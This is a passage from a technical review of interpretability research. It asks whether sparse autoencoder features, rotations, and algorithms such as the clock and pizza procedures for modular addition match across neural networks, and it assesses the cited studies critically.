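| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, so the percentage of shared features depends on the SAE as well as the network. The ReLU features aren't necessarily more accurate, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Longer training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

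#### Unstable features in a stable subspace

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something that every SAE finds. Gerasimov and colleagues use artificial data in 32 dimensions to show how the second could happen. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Many different sets of directions can describe the points of a plane about equally well, and each SAE learned a different set.

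In GPT-2, the unstable directions used about 60–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable set accounted for the unstable sets of other SAEs almost as well as for its own. This alone is modest evidence of a shared region, because a set that fills 60% of the space is bound to overlap with others. But a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on other SAEs. The unstable features therefore occupy a large but reproducible region. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises from a free choice of directions within it.

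### Is there one correct dictionary?

If the network itself is built from a definite set of features, unstable SAE features are failures to find them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what would follow. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum

h = Az

where A has M columns and at most K entries of z are above zero for any input. The columns also have to be different enough that h determines z. Under these assumptions, and if the inputs combine the features in enough ways, A and z are essentially the only efficient description. Any other dictionary that rebuilds every vector must use more features in total or more at a time. If it has fewer features in total, some inputs need at least 2K of them.

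Real SAEs have too few entries for every feature and rebuild the activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently good dictionary with m entries will still find feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all but the m most common features, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

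Researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%.

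These numbers look more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features and took this as a sign of divergence. But larger SAEs contain more rare features, which both studies found are less likely to have a match, so the shared fraction can fall even as the number of shared features rises.

The theory also shows how matching by direction can miss a true pair. Suppose a feature for jazz is active only when a feature for music is. Write a for the direction of the music feature, a′ for that of the jazz feature, and z and z′ for their activations. Then for any λ of zero or more,

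za + z′a′ = (z + λz′)a + z′(a′ − λa)

The right-hand side uses the same number of features, each active on the same inputs as before, but the jazz feature now has the direction a′ − λa. If a and a′ are perpendicular and equally long, and λ is 1.1, the new direction's cosine with a′ is 0.67, just below the usual threshold. Correlation would still match the two versions of the jazz feature perfectly, because they have the same activation on every input. Where one feature implies another, Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an SAE will find when each feature is active, not its direction.

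#### How much data, and whose starting weights?

A feature may also be missing because the SAE was trained on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data. They compared these with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose.

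| Tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE | Shared features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each input. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference with 5 million tokens, and nearly as good with 25 or 50 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its features settle, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a feature is shared.

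Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs in detail. In two of them, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary and there are at least 16,384 positions, so this is very unlikely to be chance. The SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In the first pair, one feature concerns the word "average" and the other concerns mathematical formatting, and their directions have a similarity below 0.2. Their shared position is probably left over from initialisation. If so, SAEs with different starting weights might agree less than the table indicates.

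Two SAEs that begin with the same directions may end with similar ones for reasons unrelated to the networks. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had the same initial seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

### Pairs across language models

When features come from different networks, they can differ because the networks differ, as well as because the SAEs do. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that the features of different models form spaces that are similar up to transformations such as rotation, though they don't expect the individual features to be identical. They call this hypothesis analogous feature universality.

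They first paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. Both models had to divide text into tokens in the same way so that activations could be compared token by token. They then discarded pairs whose features fired mainly on things like punctuation and spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

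Next they made a table for each model. Each row held the decoder direction of one surviving feature, and matched features had the same row number in both tables. They compared the tables with two representational similarity measures, RSA and SVCCA, a version of CCA that first drops directions with little variance. Here the measures compare how the models arrange features, not how they arrange inputs. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. RSA was 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs.

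The random baseline shows that the pairing contains real information. RSA, unlike SVCCA, is sensitive to stretching, so the low RSA score means the features probably have related arrangements that differ by more than a rotation. The result applies only to the pairs the researchers kept, which they chose partly for having top tokens in common.

Groups of related features often matched well. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the partners within the group. But the 21 pairs for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, not significantly above the shuffled score of 0.17. High activation correlations didn't guarantee similar arrangements. A set of pairs with an average correlation of around 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

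Features can be matched between networks with different designs. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 ICLR paper in which Wang and colleagues identified corresponding SAE features in transformers and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

#### One dictionary for both networks

Researchers can also avoid the pairing step by training one dictionary for several networks. Lan and colleagues mention two such designs, crosscoders and universal SAEs. For networks A and B, a basic crosscoder computes a single list of features from both sets of activations and rebuilds each set from it:

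z = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + c)

ĥ_A = D_A z + b_A,  ĥ_B = D_B z + b_B

The crosscoder pairs column i of D_A with column i of D_B by construction. Because each network has its own encoder and decoder matrices, rotating one network's activations doesn't change which features the crosscoder can represent.

However, the crosscoder can combine information that neither network combines. If A encodes only x₁ and B encodes only x₂, an entry of z can equal ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which can't be computed from either network's activations alone. Researchers can check for this by trying to predict the entry from each network's activations separately. A universal SAE avoids the problem by computing z from one network's activations and using z to reconstruct every network's activations.

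Both designs can still merge different features that occur together in the training data. If the design limits how many entries may be active, using one entry for both a fur detector in A and a dog detector in B frees an entry for something else. A shared dictionary also comes from a single training run, so another seed might well give a different list of shared features.

### Do seeds differ only by a rotation?

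Networks that differ only in their random seed may be related more simply than the different models Lan and colleagues compared. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the residual streams of such networks are rotations of each other, and that one rotation is enough to map a whole dictionary of features from one network to another.

The main test used nine copies of Pythia-70m, which has a residual stream of 512 dimensions. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it unchanged to the others. The average explained variance was between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the position in the network. It was negative at most positions, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. For each of the other copies, McCann then used Procrustes to fit a rotation R to one batch of activations, and rotated that copy's activations by R before applying the SAE. Explained variance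 rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The same thing happened within a single training run. An SAE from one stage of training scored −0.86 on activations from another stage of the same network, and 0.73 after a rotation. McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) calls this the most dubious part of the experiment because it covers one pair of stages and one layer. If the result holds up, even a monitor for a single network may stop working as training continues.

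The SAE's failure without a rotation is unsurprising, since the residual stream has no favoured axes. Its success after the rotation is more informative, because a rotation can't stretch anything. The activations of the two networks must therefore vary by similar amounts along corresponding directions.

McCann also claims that R is statistically indistinguishable from a rotation chosen uniformly at random. R's average distance from the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation. Its eigenvalues were also spread around the unit circle as those of a random rotation would be. But shifting every coordinate by one place, with the last moving to the front, is not random and also gives a distance of 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann rules out simple reorderings like this one with a separate check. The tests are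 stronger evidence that R is far from the identity than that it has no structure.

#### Does the rotation match features?

High explained variance doesn't show that the individual features match. In a second experiment, on a tiny transformer that checks brackets, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same average and covariance as the activations. (Covariance describes how much the coordinates vary, separately and together.) The noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98, though it contained no features of any network. Rotated activations from other seeds scored only slightly better, between 0.976 and 0.990, so most of their score requires only the right covariance.

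A more direct test is whether each feature fires on the same text in both networks. McCann ran the same SAE on the activations of two Pythia networks and correlated each feature's values across the two. The rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. With the rotation, between 15% and 51% of the features, depending on the position, had a correlation above 0.5. But even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a feature's values. Part of the shortfall may come from features near their firing threshold, which a small error in the rotation can switch on or off. These results are much better evidence that the spaces match than that the features are universal up to rotation, as McCann concludes.

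#### A conflict between two results

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia network and compared their decoder directions without a rotation. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the two networks' decoders are aligned, while their encoders read from rotated directions.

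This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Suppose an SAE with encoder E and decoder D works well on activations h, ignoring the constants. For the rotated activations Rh, the equivalent SAE has the encoder ERᵀ, which undoes the rotation, and the decoder RD, which reapplies it. If R is random, each rotated decoder direction should be almost perpendicular to any given direction in the other SAE. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044, in size. The best of 4,096 such cosines should average about 0.16, far below 0.9.

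So the high cosines must come from something other than features that are the same up to a random rotation. One possible source is shared starting weights. If both SAEs start with the same random decoder directions and training hardly moves them, the directions will match regardless of what the networks contain. McCann's Pythia SAEs were trained on only about 65,000 tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's, so McCann's decoders may not have moved far. The encoders could still have adapted enough to give good reconstructions, and the noise experiment shows that good reconstructions don't require meaningful features.

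This explanation fits the figures but remains a conjecture. At the final layer, only 62% of the features had a match above 0.5, so the directions must have moved further apart there for some reason. A simple test would be to rotate one decoder by R before comparing it with the other. The best cosines should be high if the features are the same up to rotation, but should fall from about 0.9 to about 0.16 if the match comes from shared starting weights. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would also test this.

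McCann is right that a high cosine between unrotated decoders doesn't establish that two networks share features. But the criticism doesn't apply to all the earlier work McCann cites. To compare networks, Bricken et al. and Lan et al. paired features by their activations, which don't change when the residual stream is rotated.

The evidence on steering is also incomplete. McCann took three steering vectors from one Pythia network and added them, unrotated, to the activations of others. The vectors changed the output probabilities of these networks between 1.8 and 10 times as much as those of the original network. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, gives only the size of a change. The result shows that the vectors disrupted the other networks, but it doesn't show that they pushed them in the opposite direction. If McCann is right, rotating the vectors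 first should fix this, but the post only predicts that improvement.

### Features, subspaces or whole spaces?

The whole space matches more reliably between seeds than any part of it. A single rotation of the residual stream aligns most of the activations' variance, and it doesn't depend on how an SAE divides the space into features. But the rotation maps every direction in one network to a direction in the other, including directions that carry no feature, so it can't be used to identify which features the networks share.

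Individual pairing works for some features, mainly those that fire often and reappear in SAEs trained with different seeds. Testing first whether a feature reappears across seeds would make comparisons between networks easier to interpret. If a feature disappears when we retrain the SAE on the same network, its absence from another network is weak evidence that the two networks differ.

For many of the remaining features, it makes more sense to match subspaces than individual features. Suppose one SAE describes a plane by features u and v, and another describes it by (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. Feature u distinguishes an input with u = 1 and v = 0 from one with u = 0 and v = 1, but (u + v)/√2 is 0.71 for both. These two features have different level sets, so they don't match by their invariances. But each SAE's two features together distinguish exactly the same inputs, so as pairs they have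 the same invariances.

Matching a subspace is enough for some purposes. A monitor that tracked all the activity in the plane would work equally well with either pair of directions, though it would also react to everything else the plane encodes. But a steering vector needs one specific direction, which the subspace alone doesn't determine.

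## If two networks compute the same thing differently, do they share features?

Two networks can reach the same answers by different steps, and then no rotation or reordering will make all their layers match. In the invented example of the two polynomial networks, only one computed x₁² along the way. Among trained networks, the best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock face, that number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

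### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that the networks used two different procedures. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, for example, the number a sits at an angle of 30a degrees, so 10 has the coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1).

The clock procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the two angles. For 10 and 3 that makes 300 + 90 = 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it has to multiply:

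cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The result is (0.87, 0.5), the point for 1. A transformer can use attention to do the multiplication.

The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. For 10 and 3 the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The average of every pair whose sum is 1 lies on the same line through the centre. The average of 0 and 1 is on that line near the edge, and the average of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side. The lines for all the answers divide the disc into slices.

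To get from the half angle to the answer, the network needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU units can compute absolute values, as network A did with |x₁ − x₂|. In a simple version, an average at (x, y) becomes

u = |x| − |y|,  v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 10 and 3, this gives (0.18, 0.09), which points at 27 degrees. The nearest number is 1, at 30 degrees. Trained networks use a more complicated formula of the same kind.

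The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two procedures give a candidate answer c the scores

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair. The pizza gives it 0.97 for 0 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

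These formulas suggest ways to tell the procedures apart. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so the output of a pizza network should react in the same way to a small change in either number's vector. The score of the right answer should also depend on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
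|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the reactions to the two numbers | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to its spread among all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When only a single circle was kept in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula explained 75%. Networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine the two procedures, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers used circles at all.

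### Comparing the features one by one

The two networks can share some features and not others. Both start with the positions of a and b on a circle, and both end with a score for each answer. In between, the clock computes a point that is the same for all pairs with the same sum, so it doesn't change if we add 1 to a and subtract 1 from b. The pizza's average does change. For example, it is different for (0, 1) and (10, 3). The two intermediate results have different level sets, so relabelling the values of one can't produce the other. In this case, the two mechanisms differ in which input changes leave an intermediate result unchanged, even though the same changes leave both networks' final answers unchanged.

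The circles cause a different problem. On one circle in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, each number was 17/59 of a turn from the next, and on another it was 3/59. One coordinate on each circle gives the features

cos(2π × 17a/59) and cos(2π × 3a/59)

Because 59 is prime, each of these features gives two different numbers the same value only if they add up to 59. The features therefore have the same level sets, so they match by that test. But neighboring numbers are 7 apart on the first circle and 20 apart on the second. We can tell the features apart only by comparing which numbers they give nearly equal values.

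### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat such features as versions of one another. Renaming every number a as 17a modulo 59 puts the numbers in order around the first circle, and it preserves addition because 17(a + b) = 17a + 17b. After renaming, units from clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention look much alike. Before the ReLU, each unit's value is roughly the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. This matches features by kind, as we might match a detector of horizontal lines with a detector of vertical lines.

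McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us work out a number modulo 12 from its remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3. For example, the sum 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the answer modulo 12 is 1, 5 or 9. It also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. The answer must be 1, since that is the only number in both lists.

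A wave that repeats every four numbers has the same value at 1, 5 and 9, so a unit that computes it can identify that group. When the modulus is a prime like 59, there are no exact groups, but a wave can respond almost equally to numbers that are 7 apart. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets. Each wave makes some answers more likely, and the network adds up the effects of several waves. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen waves needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus. In all three kinds of network, the number of waves grew at roughly that rate. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use waves that pick out exact groups.

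On this view, clock and pizza are two ways to implement one algorithm, just as a programmer can write the same search procedure with a linked list or a queue. There is good evidence that these networks are built from waves, since replacing units with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact. But the theorem that units respond to approximate cosets holds for any wave-shaped unit, as stated in its proof, so it can't show that two networks combine their waves in the same way, which is the step where clock and pizza are supposed to differ.

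#### Is there a clock at all?

Later the same year, some of the same researchers argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that this difference mostly disappears too. They took the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analysed the totals that reach the ReLU units after attention, grouping the units in each network that had the same wave. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc, as they should if the network averages two points on a circle.

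A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors, needed four directions. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because the network keeps each number's position separate. A linear map turns the torus into the disc by adding the two positions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all the networks learn the torus or a projection of it, and that the pure clock does not occur naturally.

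Transformers with constant and ordinary attention are probably more alike than their names suggest, but the researchers' own measurements also show differences. They trained hundreds of networks and compared designs with a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. For the inputs that excite each unit most, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was only 0.03, compared with at least 0.17 between either and the side-by-side design. But on the first test in the table above, the two were 0.77 apart, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that they are very close under all metrics. The researchers also found a few units in the ordinary transformers that respond to a wave in a + b, which averaging alone would not produce at that stage.

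### Levels of description

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which to explain a system: what problem it solves, how it solves it, and how the physical parts carry this out. For modular addition we need at least one more:

| What we compare | Are clock and pizza the same? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes |
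| The overall strategy of combining several waves | Yes |
| The operations that combine the two numbers | No, if one multiplies and the other averages |
| The weights | No, but two seeds of either kind would differ too |

Even experts can find it hard to say which of Marr's levels they are working at. McCracken and colleagues describe their discovery as an abstract algorithm but assign it to the first level, which concerns the problem being solved rather than the algorithm.

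Computer scientists had the same difficulty with ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, give the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One version divides and keeps the remainder, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12 in one step. Another subtracts 18 repeatedly, going from 48 to 30 to 12. People could disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. But if we program both for a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, and write numbers as rows of strokes, the difference between them disappears because the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly.

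Blass and colleagues argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One reason is the problem of chains again, since a series of changes, each too small to matter, can connect two clearly different algorithms. Another is that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on what we want to use the algorithm for. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, one where every program is its own algorithm and one where all programs that compute the same function share an algorithm. It calls the choice "a subjective decision".

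Once we choose a level of description, whether two networks match at that level is a factual question, so comparisons need not be arbitrary. Williams and colleagues similarly accept that high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network can serve different explanatory goals.

### Interpretive equivalence

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two networks' procedures without first working out what the procedures are. Sun and Toneva call a description of a network's procedure an interpretation, and any network it correctly describes an implementation of that interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

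Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. For networks 1 and 2, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should still follow the same procedure.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn network 1's representation into its variant's, and the reverse. Do the same for network 1 and network 2.
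3. Score 1 if network 1 is at least as close to its own variant as to network 2, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the two networks exchanged, and add the scores.
5. Repeat everything n times. If the total is s, then

   congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If both networks follow the same procedure, network 2 should be another implementation of that procedure, and network 1 should be closer to network 2 than to its own variant about half the time. Then s/n and congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If this is true 80% of the time, congruity is 0.4.

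#### Procedures written by hand

Sun and Toneva first tested networks whose procedures they knew because they had written the procedures themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six procedures begin by sorting the list. One then checks whether the differences between neighbours are all equal, and another checks whether even and odd numbers alternate. The other two of the six look for duplicates by counting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are the same.

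Sun and Toneva turned each procedure into a transformer and trained 100 variants to follow the same steps. The variants had between two and six layers and differed greatly in width, and all were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure, and similar architecture alone can't explain this because their designs varied so much. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score can also reflect partial similarity between procedures.

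#### Language models

The second test used indirect-object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task and that the Pythia models use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads had produced for a sentence with the names swapped.

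Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work and suggests that researchers could study a small Pythia model to learn how a larger one does the task. But this result is weaker evidence than the first test, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, so congruity between them might have been low even if they had used the same procedure. Two pairs from different families also scored higher than the others, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

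A third test compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next token and naming parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Scores from different experiments are probably not comparable. The 0.48 is above the average for two ways of checking a sorted list, but few people would say the two language tasks are more alike than those two procedures.

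#### Choosing the level

Researchers who use congruity still have to choose a level of description. They do this in the first step, when they decide which changes leave the procedure the same. If they allowed any change that preserves the answers, a clock network could count as a variant of a pizza network.

Sun and Toneva prove a general version of this point. The description "take the input and give the output" is coarse enough to fit any two networks with the same outputs. A larger network can also run both networks and average their answers, so either network's procedure correctly describes it. If equivalence only requires the networks to match at some level of description, then all networks with the same outputs are equivalent. Fixing the level avoids this, though one network may still have several correct interpretations, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found for circuits.

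### Is a feature a role or part of a procedure?

On a functionalist view, a feature is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar idea in philosophy, that an internal state gets its content from its place in a working system. A functionalist can say that clock and pizza networks share a feature for the sum, because in both networks the two input numbers determine the feature and the feature determines the answer. Grant's Model Alignment Search tests for such shared roles.

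On a mechanist view, the procedure matters as well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to go step by step from cause to effect without gaps. By this standard, computing a sum by multiplying differs from computing it by averaging. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that researchers should not assume whatever their method reveals is a mechanism. In image classifiers, for example, how selectively a unit responded was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it.

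If two features have had the same role so far, a functionalist has no particular reason to expect them to behave differently on inputs outside the training range, but a mechanist can calculate where they should. Suppose something doubles the length of the vector for 10 before the network adds 3. In the clock procedure, this doubles the products without changing their direction, so the answer is still 1. In the pizza procedure, it pulls the average towards 10, and the formulas above give 9.

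The sorting procedures are another example. As written, the one that checks for equal differences would accept a list of ten 4s, because all the differences are zero, while the one that checks for alternating even and odd numbers would reject it. Ordinary tests would not reveal this disagreement, because a random list almost never consists of a single repeated number.

#### What happens outside the training range

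To study such cases, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* In each training string, either every opening bracket had a later partner that closed it, or the numbers of opening and closing brackets were unequal, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind.

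The researchers then tested strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as they would if they only counted brackets, and others rejected nearly all of them. So networks that behaved the same way in training had learned different rules.

A small third group of networks accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on that rule for ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks suppressed it only on familiar inputs. If so, we may not be able to predict what a network will do with unusual inputs even when we correctly understand how it handles ordinary ones.

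Attention patterns on ordinary strings did help predict the rule. Networks with heads that tracked nesting errors were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. Li and colleagues removed these patterns by making all heads attend equally to every earlier position. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of error-tracking head but strengthened it in networks with another, so heads of the second type had apparently been weakening the rule they helped predict.

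On ordinary strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A feature's role can therefore change outside the training range. This is a problem both for a functionalist who establishes roles only on ordinary inputs and for a mechanist who identifies the working parts by removing them and testing on those inputs. Before moving a monitor from one network to another, it would be safer to repeat the interventions on the kinds of unusual input the monitor is supposed to catch.

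## Does invariance ever single out one correct match?

Even if a match passes every test on unusual inputs, a different match might pass them too. This can happen when the features are arranged symmetrically, or when the maps between the networks are so flexible that almost any match would pass.

### The corners of a square

Suppose we know four features in a network, A, B, C and D, only by the distances between them, for instance between their SAE directions. Each is 1 from the next, going round in order, and opposite ones are 1.41 apart, so they form a square. A second network has four features with the same distances. Of the 24 ways to pair the features one to one, 8 preserve all the distances, because we can pair A with any corner of the second square and then go round in either direction. Measuring the distances more accurately won't help us choose among the eight.

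If both squares have the same irregularity, fewer matches remain:

| Irregularity | Matches that preserve all distances |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Diagonal AC is longer | 4 |
| Side AB is longer | 2 |
| Sides AB and BC are longer, by different amounts | 1 |

If only AB has length 1.2, its counterpart must be the one side of that length in the second network. We can still exchange A and B, as long as we also exchange C and D. If BC also differs from the remaining sides, with length 1.1, B is the only corner where the two unusual sides meet, so we can identify its counterpart and then those of the other three corners. An irregularity helps only if it is larger than our measurement errors.

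Trained networks can contain nearly perfect symmetries. For example, networks trained on addition modulo 59 learn to represent the numbers as points on circles. Two of these circles can be matched in 118 ways, because a given point on one can line up with any of the 59 points on the other, and the remaining points can follow in either direction. We know which point stands for 10 only because we know which input produced it.

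### Newman and Quine

Max Newman raised a more radical problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, that is, the pattern of relations among things but not what the things or relations are. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we like, because some relation always arranges its members in that pattern. For example, four coins have the structure of a square if we split them into two pairs, call the coins within each pair "opposite", and call any two coins from different pairs "adjacent". If we don't specify the relation, saying that a collection has a certain structure tells us only how many members it has.

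This objection doesn't apply to the matches between squares because we chose the relation, distance in activation space, before looking for a match. If we could define a new distance for each pair of networks, we could make any four features match any other four.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and nobody can point to a rabbit without pointing to a part of one. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but Quine argued that translating "same" differently could make either meaning of "gavagai" fit the answer. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies this problem to an image classifier that saw wolves only in snow, so its "wolf" might refer to snow. That case is easier than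 Quine's, because a photograph of a wolf on grass would show whether it does.

The same sort of compensation would bring back all 24 matches for the irregular square. If we pair A with the wrong corner, we can reinterpret "distance" in the second network so that every statement about distances remains true. But this reinterpretation doesn't change the effect of adding the second network's version of A to its activations, so testing such effects can rule out some matches that a description of the structure can't.

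### Maps that can fit anything

Newman's problem also arises when researchers let a computer search for the relation. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, they look for an alignment map that divides a layer's activations into parts, one for each intermediate variable of the algorithm. They then test the parts with interchange interventions, which replace a part's value on one input with its value on another. If the network's answer always changes as the algorithm's would, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

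Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for every algorithm that solves the same task as the network. They make five assumptions:

1. We could put all the possible inputs in a numbered list, as we could with all texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
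3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the later layers give that answer.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose the task is to say whether a + b is even, and the algorithm checks whether each number is even, then compares the results. Because no two inputs share an activation vector, a complicated enough map can rewrite the vectors so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. We assign one coordinate to the variable "a is even" and use a lookup table to read the variable's value from it. If the coordinate identifies the input (3, 5), the table gives "false" because 3 is odd.

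Suppose we now replace that coordinate with its value for the input (2, 7). That coordinate then identifies (2, 7), while the others still identify (3, 5). No real input produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activation vector we like. The algorithm now has an even a and an odd b, so we choose a vector that makes the network answer "odd". We can do this for every combination without using any vector twice, because there are uncountably many suitable vectors and only countably many combinations. The map therefore remains invertible.

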